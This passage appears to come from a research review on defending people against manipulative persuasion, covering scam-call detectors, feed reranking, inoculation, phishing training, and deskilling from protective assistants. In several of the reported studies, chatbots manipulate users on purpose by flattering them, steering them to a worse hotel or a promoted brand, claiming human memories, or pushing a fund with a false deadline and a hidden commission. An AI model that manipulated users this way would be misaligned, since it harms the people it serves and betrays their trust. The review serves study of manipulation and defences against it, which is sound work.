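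Kim and colleagues told 98 people that a caller might be a real prosecutor or a scammer, then played them a scripted scam call. When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 6.27 among people who saw predictions at every stage, 6.00 among people who got a single warning at that point, and 5.23 among people with no help. At the last stage the averages were 5.73, 5.63 and 4.43. Both kinds of help made people more suspicious, but predictions at every stage raised suspicion only slightly more than a single warning. Participants only rated their suspicion, so the study can't show whether warnings would make people hang up. Nobody heard a call from a real prosecutor, so the higher scores could reflect suspicion of any official caller.

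The accuracy tests did include honest conversations, all about a police officer issuing a genuine summons. Three commercial models, now well out of date, wrongly flagged an average of 24 percent of all test conversations as scams. About half of the conversations were honest, so these models raised false alarms on nearly half of the honest ones. Kim and colleagues' training cut false alarms to about 2 percent of all conversations. This is encouraging for a detector that specializes in one type of fraud, but Kim and colleagues did not test it on the many other kinds of honest call people receive.

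Google offers a detector on some of its phones that listens for scam patterns during calls and alerts the user. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the feature is off by default and can't detect every scam. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* cites the company's own research and a survey of beta users as evidence that alerts help people avoid scams. An academic detector in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) performed well with several language models, but the researchers left warning design and a user study for future work.

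### Filtered feeds

The largest trials of filtering come from social media. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a browser extension reordered people's feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices. If a post had at least four, the extension moved it far down the feed. After a week with about 91 percent less exposure to such posts, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-degree scale than a control group.

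A parallel experiment pushed hostile posts up the feed, and those participants felt 2.5 degrees colder. Across both experiments, 74 percent of participants said the extension did not affect their experience of X. These results illustrate the problem of the benevolent designer, because the same software can calm people or inflame them, and most users don't notice which it is doing.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer version with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. Over six months, five ranking methods together narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. The methods did not improve participants' knowledge of the news, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Most of that decline came from two methods, one that inserted news stories and one that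 replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. Stray and colleagues suggest that these two methods may have pushed out posts that people valued, a loss much like that from a false alarm.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials with 200,000 members of the neighborhood network Nextdoor. One trial removed offensive posts and comments from the newsfeed and suppressed notifications about them. Members saw less offensive content but used the site much as before.

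These trials show that a filter can run at scale for months and slightly change how people feel about each other. They provide much less evidence about manipulation. A tool that demotes insults would let the Larkfield pitch through, because the pitch is friendly and polite.

### What nobody has measured yet

Four experiments have tested warnings or disclosures against a chatbot with a persuasive goal: the warden study (120 participants), DISARM (488), the study of disclosed intent (1,500), and Poonsiriwong and colleagues' test of warnings during planning tasks (150). Each measured what people believed or chose. None of the blocking and rewriting studies described here did, so they offer no figure to compare with the warden's 30.4 percent. A filter that caught every manipulative message would presumably do better than the warden, but it would also remove every honest message it misjudged,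 whereas a warden's user can overrule a mistaken note.

None of these results shows how well people judge new messages after the assistant is gone. Participants in the warden study had the warden for all four decisions or for none. Smith and colleagues measured beliefs right after a single conversation, and they don't know whether the effect would grow or wear off with repeated use. One more round in the warden study would test whether people learn from the warden's notes. Everyone would make a fifth decision without a warden, and the agent would be manipulative for some people and honest for others. If former warden users resisted the manipulative agent better than the rest and still trusted the honest one, they would have learned something from the notes.

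The nearest thing to such a follow-up is Piccardi and colleagues' final survey, which participants answered the day after the experiment ended. It asked about feelings. People were still warmer toward the other party, but the drop in anger and sadness that they had reported while scrolling no longer showed up.

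## Training people before they meet the persuader

Prebunking has to protect Maria when no assistant is running. Psychologists call the idea inoculation, after a comparison with vaccines that William McGuire made in the early 1960s.

### McGuire's vaccine

McGuire studied beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year. He reasoned that people avoid arguments against what they believe, so they feel sure of such beliefs but have never practiced defending them. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) compares these people to someone who grew up without germs and then catches a strong virus.

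Seeing a weak attack on a belief should help people resist stronger attacks, provided they also learn how to answer the weak one. An inoculation starts by warning people that someone may attack their belief, which gives them a reason to prepare. It then presents weak opposing arguments and refutes them, or has people refute them. An assistant might tell Maria that sellers will try to rush her, show her a clumsy message about an offer that ends at midnight, and ask how she would check whether it really does.

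McGuire had 168 students read short essays about four health beliefs and then rate how true each belief was on a 15-point scale. Beliefs that no essay attacked averaged 12.44, and beliefs that an essay attacked averaged 9.94. When students had first read a refutation of the same arguments, the attack barely lowered the average, to 12.16. But when the refutation had dealt with different arguments against the belief, the average fell to 9.96, about the same as with no defense.

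Essays that only gave reasons for a belief raised its rating to 13.48 before any attack, but the rating fell to 10.54 after the attack, so feeling more certain after a lesson was a poor sign of protection. Reading both a refutation and supporting reasons worked better against new arguments, with an average rating of 11.25.

This is discouraging for Maria, because the next persuader may not use the trick she practiced on. McGuire thought timing explained the failure. His students read the attack right after the defense, but in two earlier experiments the attack came two days or a week later, and people resisted new arguments too. He suggested that people need time to think of support for a belief they have never had to defend, and that their motivation to do so eventually fades.

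Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, replicated the basic effect of McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students, who read the attack two to seven days after the defense. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among students with no defense, and 2.40 among students who had read only supporting reasons. For one of the two beliefs tested, about the benefits of antibiotics, inoculation did not clearly beat no defense.

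### From arguments to techniques

Most prebunking today teaches people to recognize manipulation techniques instead of defending a particular belief. In the online game Bad News, players act as producers of misinformation. Short videos explain techniques such as scapegoating, with an example of each. Designers who teach techniques don't need to predict which false claims people will meet, since a lesson on false deadlines applies to sales of both concert tickets and investment funds. Employers do something similar when they train staff to recognize phishing emails.

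Fransen and colleagues point out that teaching people to recognize manipulation techniques is a different process from McGuire's method, which gives people reasons for a belief they already hold so that the belief is harder to change. People trained in the techniques may recognize a misleading message and still be influenced by it.

McGuire's method also needs an existing belief to protect, and Maria has no opinion about the Larkfield Fund. An assistant could still use the method to protect a plan, such as her decision to compare three funds before moving any money. It would show her the excuses a seller might offer for skipping the comparison and help her answer them.

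### Discernment or more suspicion

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* is the best-known test of the videos. Its five laboratory studies measured how well people recognized manipulation techniques, how much they trusted posts and whether they would share them. Participants rated both manipulative and neutral posts, so the researchers could measure discernment.

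Critics have applied signal detection theory to inoculation. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes two studies in which inoculation made people call more things false without making them better at telling true from false. The later study used its own data.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) responded with the same method and far more data in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*. They re-analyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. Poonsiriwong and colleagues interpreted this as better discernment without general distrust.

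The sample is large enough to make a chance result unlikely. But Stafford notes that the 33 experiments were the proponents' own, so any flaw in how they chose true and false items could affect many of them. For example, if people found it easier to recognize the true items than to mistake the false ones for true, adding participants would not fix the problem. Independent researchers could check the result better by using true and false items that match in style.

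*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found a much smaller benefit. An inoculation about accuracy made people about 0.11 standard deviations better at judging false statements that favored delaying climate action. It made no meaningful difference for false statements that supported climate action or for true statements, so people did not become noticeably more cynical about the true ones.

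### Spotting emotion without spotting falsehood

A lesson can teach people to recognize manipulation without improving their judgment of what is true. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people, some of whom had a lesson on emotionally manipulative language and got better at spotting it. But according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, they were no better at telling true content from false unless they also received an accuracy prompt, a reminder to consider whether content is true.

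The researchers suspect that people tend to overlook accuracy when they browse social media. Emotional language is also an unreliable sign of falsehood, so someone who learns only to look for it will sometimes reject true reports, such as a frightening account of a flood, and believe calmly worded lies. A lesson should therefore teach checking as well. Maria might notice the pressure in the Larkfield pitch's "you can stop worrying" and still not ask who earns a commission.

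Inoculation has also done little to change people's behavior in a realistic feed. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* found that training against emotional manipulation reduced engagement with manipulative posts only when the feed contained artificial posts and all of them were emotionally manipulative. The training did not reduce engagement when the posts were real tweets, or when the artificial posts used other techniques as well. Maria's conversation is closer to the mixed feed, because the manipulative sentences are mixed with friendly and useful ones.

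### How long the protection lasts

Researchers have usually tested people right after training. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* is a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 42,530 people, and 35 of the studies measured effects immediately. Those 35 studies can't show whether people would still be protected weeks later.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports that the protection people gained from texts and videos could last about a month, while protection gained from games appeared to fade sooner. It also compared three follow-up videos for people who had watched a lesson on emotional manipulation. One repeated the lesson, one warned again about the threat of misinformation without explaining the technique, and one explained the technique again without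 the warning. Reminders that refreshed people's memory prolonged the effect, which suggests that people lose protection largely because they forget what they learned.

An assistant could send Maria a one-minute refresher every few weeks, or just before she opens an investment app. The second option would make the boost depend partly on the assistant, since someone reminded before every risky decision is no longer judging alone.

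### Playing the part of a language model

Few studies have tested advance training against a persuasive chatbot. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which people play the part of a language model being trained. They predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally choose between two acceptable responses to earn a reward. The tutorial also shows examples of manipulation and has people construct persuasive messages about losing weight, so it resembles prebunking as well as a lesson about AI.

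About half of the 274 participants did the tutorial, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another tried to get money from people by any means, without raising it for a cause. The third helped people choose a hotel and prominently displayed some as "Featured."

| Conversation | Persuaded after the history video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
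|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money with no cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel booking | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Fan and colleagues report that the tutorial cut the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent. The odds are the number of people who were persuaded divided by the number who held out. In the video group, 79 were persuaded and 54 held out, compared with 68 and 73 in the tutorial group. That is a drop in the odds of about 36 percent, or 42 percent after adjusting for differences such as education and earlier trust in AI. The share of people persuaded fell by 11 percentage points. The 42 percent estimate is imprecise, since the data fit a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 4 to 65 percent. None of the three conversations showed a reliable effect by itself.

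The tutorial reduced donations to a real charity about as much as it reduced payments to the chatbot with no cause. If we count the charity as the honest persuader, discernment did not improve, at 43.5 points in the video group and 43.0 in the tutorial group. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may make people more resistant to good and bad persuasion alike.

They also found some evidence that the tutorial affected the two requests differently. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). Counting everyone in each group, including those who gave nothing, the average donation was slightly higher with the tutorial (about $50 against $47), and the average payment to the chatbot with no cause was lower (about $11 against $20). This would be a good sign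 if it held up, but only 11 people in each group agreed to pay that chatbot, and participants knew that nobody would take their money.

It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. People rated their own knowledge of AI higher afterward, but neither those ratings nor trust in AI predicted who resisted persuasion. The two groups also did very different things, with one playing an interactive game and the other watching a video. Fan and colleagues tested persuasion in the same session as the tutorial and did not follow participants up, so it is unknown whether the protection would last until the next day.

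In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) argues that students need to experience being misled by an AI, not just know how AI goes wrong. Komissarov compares telling them only that AI makes mistakes to McGuire's essays of supporting reasons, which raised readers' confidence more than their resistance to persuasion. The evidence so far is informal observation from Komissarov's own courses, and Komissarov calls the approach untested for AI.

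### Briefing people or warning them live

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared advance training with live warnings in an experiment with two tasks, planning a trip to Paris and researching a work presentation. The chatbot sent each person 28 messages, 10 of them scripted to manipulate. In those 10, it flattered the person, favored one brand, claimed to have human memories, introduced topics the person hadn't raised, or encouraged something harmful.

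Two groups read a briefing on these five patterns first, and one of them also wrote a manipulative message. Two other groups got no briefing but saw an animated dog beside the chat. When a language model detected a pattern, the dog barked, named the suspected pattern and asked a question about the message. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

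| Group | Followed steered advice | Manipulative messages flagged | Adjusted p-value against no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% | |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% | 0.073 |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% | 0.073 |
| Dismissible warning | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.004 |
| Warning with required reply | 63.0% | 0.7% | 0.147 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the help had no effect. The researchers raised theirs to account for multiple comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the dismissible warning differed significantly from no help.

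Groups of 30 are too small to rank the four kinds of help reliably. Compliance within a group had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The briefings lowered compliance by about 12 points, but the true effect could be anywhere from a few points to more than 20. The two briefing groups had nearly the same result, which makes it more likely that briefing had some effect.

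The 6-point gap between the dismissible warning and the briefings is within the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't show that warnings work better than training. It also doesn't show that requiring a reply makes a warning worse, and required replies have reduced overreliance on AI in some one-off decisions. Reliably detecting a true difference of 5 points would take about 250 people per group.

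If the briefing really lowered compliance by 12 points, that was surprisingly close to the 18-point effect of warnings that were still on screen. But the experiment tested the briefing within the same session, before people had much time to forget it.

### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged any of the manipulative messages. The dismissible warning changed people's choices, but it did not lead them to flag noticeably more messages or report more manipulation afterward.

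Part of the explanation may be that flagging was extra work, and people had little reason to flag a message the dog had just barked at. But the survey after the tasks required no flagging, and people who had seen the dismissible warnings did not report more manipulation there either. A warning may get people to pause or check a detail without leading them to form a view about the chatbot's motives. In the trip task, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than a nearby alternative, and participants could look up both on Google. Half of the people with no help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who got dismissible warnings.

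Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that a short warning triggers a quick reaction, while writing a reply uses up attention people need to judge the message. They didn't measure attention or mental effort, so this is a hypothesis. They also suggest that people who have to explain themselves may end up justifying the choice they were about to make.

People also sometimes noticed the chatbot's persuasion without resisting it. The briefed groups flagged the most messages, though the differences could be due to chance. People flagged the chatbot's claims of human memories in 14 percent of cases, more often than any other pattern, but still followed the advice that came with those claims 73.3 percent of the time. People who did better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more messages but were no less likely to follow the chatbot's advice. In an earlier experiment that Poonsiriwong and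 colleagues describe, people who correctly saw that a shopping assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

Following the advice was not always a mistake, though. A chatbot that compliments someone's taste and then suggests a good museum has used flattery, but the person may still want to see the museum. The hotel choice was a clearer test because one option was worse on both price and rating. The compliance rates also exclude choices made after ordinary messages, so they can't show whether warned participants turned down good advice too. That matters because about a third of the warnings in the dismissible group appeared on messages that the script had not made manipulative.

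If a warning changes people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation, it may work more like a nudge than a boost. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call a monitor that gives such warnings a second layer of persuasion, which someone with bad motives could use to steer people. They want independent auditors to check it and want it to run on the user's own device. They also suggest testing a briefing followed by light warnings, because the briefed groups flagged the most messages and the dismissible warning changed the most choices.

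## What phishing shows about training users and filtering email

Most tests of prebunking end within an hour of the lesson, but some tests of phishing training have tracked what people did for months afterward. Phishing emails appear to come from a bank, a colleague or an IT department, and aim to get people to open a harmful link or give away a password. Employers have fought them for about twenty years by both filtering mail and training staff, and some have let researchers assign the training at random.

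The usual way to train users is embedded phishing training. An employer sends staff a harmless imitation of a phishing email, and anyone who falls for it lands on a page that explains the test and how to recognize phishing in future. The training is meant as a boost, to help staff judge later emails better on their own.

### Eight months in a hospital system

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyzes a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital system randomly divided the staff into five groups of about 3,950. Each month for eight months, every employee received one of ten simulated phishing emails, or lures. In the control group, employees who clicked the link saw only an error page. In the other four groups, they saw a training page that was either static or interactive, and either general or based on the email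 that had just fooled them.

On average, trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. The choice of lure made a much bigger difference.

| What the email was about | Clicked, no training | Clicked, average of four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset for a suspended account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| A problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| A document to view | 11.1% | 10.0% |
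| New building evacuation rules | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| A traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| A change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training cut clicks on the login email by two-thirds, but few people fell for that email anyway. Training made almost no difference to clicks on the vacation email, which fooled nearly a third of the staff. Two of the researchers, Dameff and Mirian, told security staff in a 2025 conference talk, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, that "whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate." An employer could make any training look successful by sending harder test emails in January than in December.

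In an organization of 1,000 people, about 111 would click on the document email without training and 100 with it, and a single click may be enough for the attacker. Many people who passed the early tests also clicked later. About 10 percent of the staff clicked in the first month, and 56 percent had clicked at least once by the eighth.

The effect is small partly because few people read the training. Staff completed only 24 percent of the sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. They completed later sessions about as often as their first, so fatigue doesn't explain the lack of interest. The method also teaches only people who click, and in a typical month about nine in ten didn't. Control group members may have learned something too, because an error page after a strange email is a hint that something was wrong.

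Ho and colleagues also looked at the online security course that every employee must take once a year. Staff who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as staff who had last taken it over a year earlier. Because everyone had to take it, this comparison shows only that taking the course recently didn't help more than taking it more than a year ago.

### Who finishes the training

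One result looked more promising. Staff who completed at least one interactive session had 19 percent lower odds of clicking on a later lure than staff who received interactive training but never completed a session.

This may be a selection effect. The trial assigned training at random, but staff decided whether to finish it. Someone who answers every question on a page they could close is probably more careful with email. For example, careful people might click on 10 percent of lures and everyone else on 12 percent, whatever training they get. If only the careful people finish the exercise, their odds of clicking will be about 19 percent lower than everyone else's, even if the exercise taught them nothing.

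Ho and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. If carefulness alone explained the result, people who finished the static page should also have clicked less than those who didn't, and they did not. But finishing the static page took only a click on a button at the bottom, while finishing the interactive exercise meant answering all the questions, so the people who finished the exercise may have been a more careful group. Ho and colleagues leave the question open.

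Selection can also make training look harmful. Each additional static session a person completed was associated with 18.5 percent higher odds of clicking on a later lure, but only people who keep clicking on lures get the chance to complete several sessions.

A trial could test whether the exercise causes the gain by randomly requiring some staff to finish it. Even if the exercise causes the whole gain, it would lower a 31 percent click rate only to about 27 percent.

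### Trained staff who did worse

In an earlier trial, training appeared to backfire. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent eight simulated emails to each of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page, which they were free to close, when they fell for an email, for example by entering a password. They fell for 2,730 emails, or about 4.6 percent of those sent to them. The other half, who saw no training, fell for 2,155, or about 3.7 percent.

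The researchers surveyed staff afterward to find out why. Of those who remembered the training page, 43 percent said it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just stopped a real attack. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

A later study by some of the same researchers tested the lesson separately from the reminder that comes with it. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees. Some of those who failed a test saw the training page. Others got only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean mandatory training. The control group got no follow-up.

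Of the people who failed at least one test, 7.9 percent of the control group failed all three, compared with 0.7 percent of those who saw the training page and 1.5 percent of those who got the warning email. That is about ten people, one person and two people, too few to show whether the training page or the warning email was better. But on the more common outcome of clicking a link, the warning email did better than the training page. Mandatory training made no detectable difference for people who had failed twice.

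Interviews with 25 employees supported this. Most of those who had seen the training page closed it as soon as they realized the email was a test. People who had failed repeatedly could often list the signs of phishing, and they blamed their failures on the volume of email and a lack of time. Lain and colleagues conclude that the training works as a nudge, reminding people that phishing exists. This may also explain why the two trials disagree. The tests came a few weeks apart in the six-week study but about two months apart on average in the 15-month study, which may be long enough for a reminder to wear off.

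*Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (2026) tested a reminder alone in a trial at a Norwegian hospital. Staff filled in a survey, which for half of them included a message about the conflict between knowing the risks of phishing and clicking anyway. Later, 44 percent of those who had seen the message clicked on a simulated phishing email, compared with 65 percent of the others. The comparison included only 66 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

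### Why laboratory studies look better

Laboratory studies mostly find that phishing training works. In the pilot study *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), people who received customized lessons improved their quiz accuracy by 20 to 25 percent, more than people who took a commercial course did.

Volunteers in laboratory studies do the training because that is what they came for. In one study that Ho and colleagues describe, they spent 15 minutes on it, while the median session at the hospital system lasted ten seconds or less. Laboratory volunteers also usually take the quiz soon after training, and other research finds that scores return to their old level within four or five months. A quiz about phishing also prompts people to pay attention to it, and attention may be the main thing busy employees lack.

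Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that compulsory training did not reduce clicks on simulated phishing emails among 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. Most of the employees had to watch videos and pass a quiz, and about half of these also practiced on sample emails. Each employee then received one simulated phishing email within three months. Among trained staff, 10.5 percent clicked, compared with 9.8 percent of untrained staff.

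The title overstates the result. The untrained group had only 462 people, so the data are compatible with training lowering clicks by about two points, as it did at the hospital system. Trained staff may also have done better on the hardest lures and worse on the easiest, but too few untrained people received each kind to be sure.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favorable field result. Over a year at 20 companies with about 1,300 employees in total, anyone who failed a phishing test had to complete a short course before returning to regular work. The failure rate fell from 8.5 percent in January to 4.2 percent by the last quarter. But the study had no untrained group, and the lures changed from month to month, with individual lures fooling between 0 and 36 percent of their recipients.

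Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70 percent of people who failed once never failed again, which they credit to the feedback. Chance alone could produce a similar figure, since the average lure fooled about 5 percent of recipients, and someone with a 5 percent chance of failing each test has a 77 percent chance of passing the next five. Better evidence for training is that new employees, less than a tenth of the workforce, accounted for about a quarter of the failures, though this may also be because they know less about what a genuine company email looks like.

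Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, looked for the same confusion in the records of 17 simulated campaigns at a university with 19,341 staff. People who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for everyone else. Most of this difference arose because some people are generally more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The increase nearly vanished when the page urged people to report suspicious email and also included either an emotional appeal or rules of thumb. Everyone who clicked saw some page, so the study can't show how they would have done without one.

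The increase was largest when the next email used the same persuasion cues, such as urgency or authority. If people had learned to recognize a trick, they should have done best when they saw it again. This is a bad sign for prebunking, which relies on people recognizing techniques, although a page shown after a mistake is a much weaker lesson than a video or a game.

### What email filters catch and miss

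Filters check whether a message comes from a server the claimed sender has authorized, and whether anyone altered it on the way. They also scan its text, links and attachments, and some check a link again when the user clicks it.

To test people, researchers have to let simulated phishing emails past the filter. At UC San Diego Health, a configuration error left Microsoft's filter on for one control cohort in each of two months, and it quarantined nearly all of the simulated emails. In the Norwegian trial, the hospital's filter marked the first test email as spam until the researchers arranged for it to pass. Training trials therefore measure how people handle emails that a filter might have stopped. Neither incident shows how often filters catch real attacks, since criminals can keep rewriting an email until it gets through.

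Some phishing emails get past filters. In their 15-month study, Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. In the last five months, the reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, totalling 28,830 emails, that had got past the company's filter. Nobody counted the emails the filter had stopped, so its miss rate is unknown. Filters let some doubtful messages through on purpose, because blocking genuine mail causes problems. In a 2023 IBM study cited by Ho and colleagues, phishing was still the largest single source of data breaches, at 16 percent, after two decades of filter development.

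Companies can also deliver doubtful emails with a warning. In the 15-month study, staff clicked on about 10 percent of simulated emails without a warning and under 4 percent of those with one. Training lowered clicks by 1.7 percentage points at UC San Diego Health and didn't lower them at all in the 15-month study. A generic warning that the email looked suspicious worked about as well as one that listed the reasons, but in Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, a warden with a fixed notice did much worse than one that could explain itself. A generic warning may be enough for phishing because the safe response is obvious, whereas someone in a conversation may need advice on what to do next. The email study overstates the benefit of warnings, because they appeared only on simulated phishing emails and so were never false alarms.

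Staff reports help companies block phishing emails that their filters missed. About 10 percent of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour, soon enough for a company to warn others or block the rest of a campaign. Rozema and Davis found that for 9 of 17 lures, someone reported the email before anyone clicked on it. A company can therefore benefit from its most alert employees even if the average employee doesn't improve.

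Suspicious staff also report harmless emails. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, staff reported 7,191 messages apart from the simulated ones, and about half were harmless. These mistakes made little extra work, because a stricter second filter sorted the reports and left only about 1.5 a day for a person to check.

### Safeguards that make a mistake harmless

Ho and colleagues suggest that organizations with limited money would gain more from technical measures than from training. They recommend two measures that still work after someone has clicked a phishing link.

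A password manager stores each password with the address of the site it belongs to. It doesn't fill in the password on a fake login page at a similar address, even if the page looks real to the user. A hardware security key, a small device used to log in, can give stronger protection by tying its response to the address of the site that asks for it. A response that a fake site collects then won't work on the real one. Neither tool needs to identify dishonest emails or rely on the user to notice anything.

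These safeguards cover only some attacks. People can still copy a password into a fake page by hand, and a security key doesn't stop them from downloading malicious software or paying a false invoice. Ho and colleagues also note that they can be awkward to use, and their trial didn't test the tools.

A similar safeguard could protect Maria without anyone judging what the platform's adviser writes. If her bank held every large transfer to a new investment for two days and let her cancel, the midnight deadline would do less damage. In Wachowiak and colleagues' file-access scenario, an operating system that never gives a coding assistant access to the whole home directory would protect users the assistant had already persuaded. Such limits also delay or prevent things that people have good reasons to do.

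### Where the comparison with AI persuasion breaks down

Nobody benefits from typing a password into a phishing site, so researchers can count failures and engineers can build tools that prevent them. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which studied phishing emails written by language models, found that people were often suspicious of the requested action even when the message looked professional. Maria's adviser, by contrast, asks for something investors do every day, and the Larkfield Fund may be a good choice for some savers. A persuader who wants only to change someone's opinion asks for no action that a tool could block.

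Email also has a sender that software can check. The Larkfield pitch comes from the platform's own chatbot, so it would pass every identity check. To catch its false deadline and hidden commission, a filter has to judge the content of the conversation, which is harder than checking an address. In Smith and colleagues' study, even the researchers agreed only moderately on which tactic a reply used.

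Phishing often succeeds because someone with a full inbox doesn't look closely, while a persuasive conversation with a chatbot can hold a person's attention for many minutes. The poor results of phishing training may therefore understate how much lessons on manipulation could help, because knowledge could matter more once people are paying attention. But a chatbot can also answer Maria's doubts as she raises them, which a single email can't do.

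Reporting phishing works because many employees receive the same or similar emails. A chatbot can write something different to each person, so one person's report may not match what anyone else sees. Reports could still help if they identified the chatbot or the company behind it.

Phishing trials also show little about how well people tell fake emails from genuine ones, because they measure how often people fall for fakes but seldom how often the same people ignore genuine emails. The hospital's most effective lure imitated a notice about vacation policy, and an employee who learned to distrust all such notices would have passed that test. This omission matters more with AI advisers, because honest and manipulative advice can look alike for most of a conversation.

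The effect of the lure is probably the phishing result that applies best to AI persuasion. Changing the email moved the click rate by as much as 29 percentage points, while training moved it by less than two on average. An AI persuader can switch tactics within a single conversation, so a lesson that works against one scripted chatbot may do little against another. A useful trial of training against AI persuasion would need several different persuaders, some honest advisers, and an untrained group that talks to all of them.

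## Whether relying on a protective assistant erodes the user's own skill

The phishing trials mostly tested whether training adds a skill, but an assistant that does the judging for people might take one away. Suppose Maria spends a year with a warden that points out every false deadline and hidden commission, and then a seller reaches her by telephone, where the warden can't listen. Critics of such assistants expect her to handle the call worse than she would have a year earlier, which they call deskilling. The word covers several different changes, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

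### Four changes with one name

Strictly, deskilling means losing a skill one already had by relying on a tool to do the work. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes this loss as gradual. Each decision to hand a task to AI may be sensible, but it leaves the doctor with a little less practice, and over time the skill fades. People also use the word when someone never acquires a skill, stops trying for a while, or overestimates their ability.

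| Change | Maria after a year with the assistant | How she would do on a test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | She used to ask who earns a commission and no longer thinks of it | Worse than she once did and worse than people who never had the assistant, even weeks later |
| Skill never acquired | She never learns to ask, because the assistant always got there first | As well as before, but worse than people who practiced alone |
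| Temporary drop in effort | She could spot the trick but doesn't look for it | Worse right after using the assistant, then back to normal |
| Misplaced confidence | She judges as well as before but believes she has improved | As well as before, with more certainty than her answers deserve |

These changes need different remedies. Maria could regain a lost skill by practicing. If she had only stopped trying, a reminder might be enough. If she were overconfident, she would need to see her own score.

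An experiment can tell a lost skill from a temporary drop in effort if it has new items, a delayed test and a control group that does the same tasks without the assistant. The test should come days or weeks after people last used the assistant, since a drop in effort may pass within hours, while a lost skill should stay lost until the person practices again. Researchers can also measure confidence by asking people how likely each answer is to be right. Someone who is 90 percent sure on average but right 60 percent of the time is overconfident.

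Trattner proposes a trial with all of these features. It would randomly assign people to an assistant that gives its verdict at once, an assistant that shows evidence and asks for their judgment first, practice without AI, or an unrelated activity. One to two weeks later, everyone would judge new claims without AI. If people who had used an assistant did worse than the unrelated-activity group, the assistant probably harmed them. If they did worse only than those who had practiced without AI, they had missed a chance to learn. Trattner notes that researchers would still need comparable tests before and after to say that anyone's skill had declined.

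### Four weeks of checking news with a chatbot

The four-week news study by Rani and colleagues came closest to testing whether reliance erodes people's skill at judging misleading content. It held sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4 but had no control group. The researchers recruited 105 people, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67. In each session, people discussed four items with the chatbot, for up to nine exchanges each, and then judged four new ones alone. The researchers had dropped 6 of their 55 items because the chatbot misjudged them in testing, so participants had little reason to doubt it.

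The chatbot's help raised accuracy by 22.4 percentage points in week 0, 15.3 in week 2 and 26.1 in week 4. Accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last. Nearly all of that fall was on fakes, where accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed. Greater trust alone would not explain this pattern, because it should have led people to accept more of the real items as well as more of the fakes.

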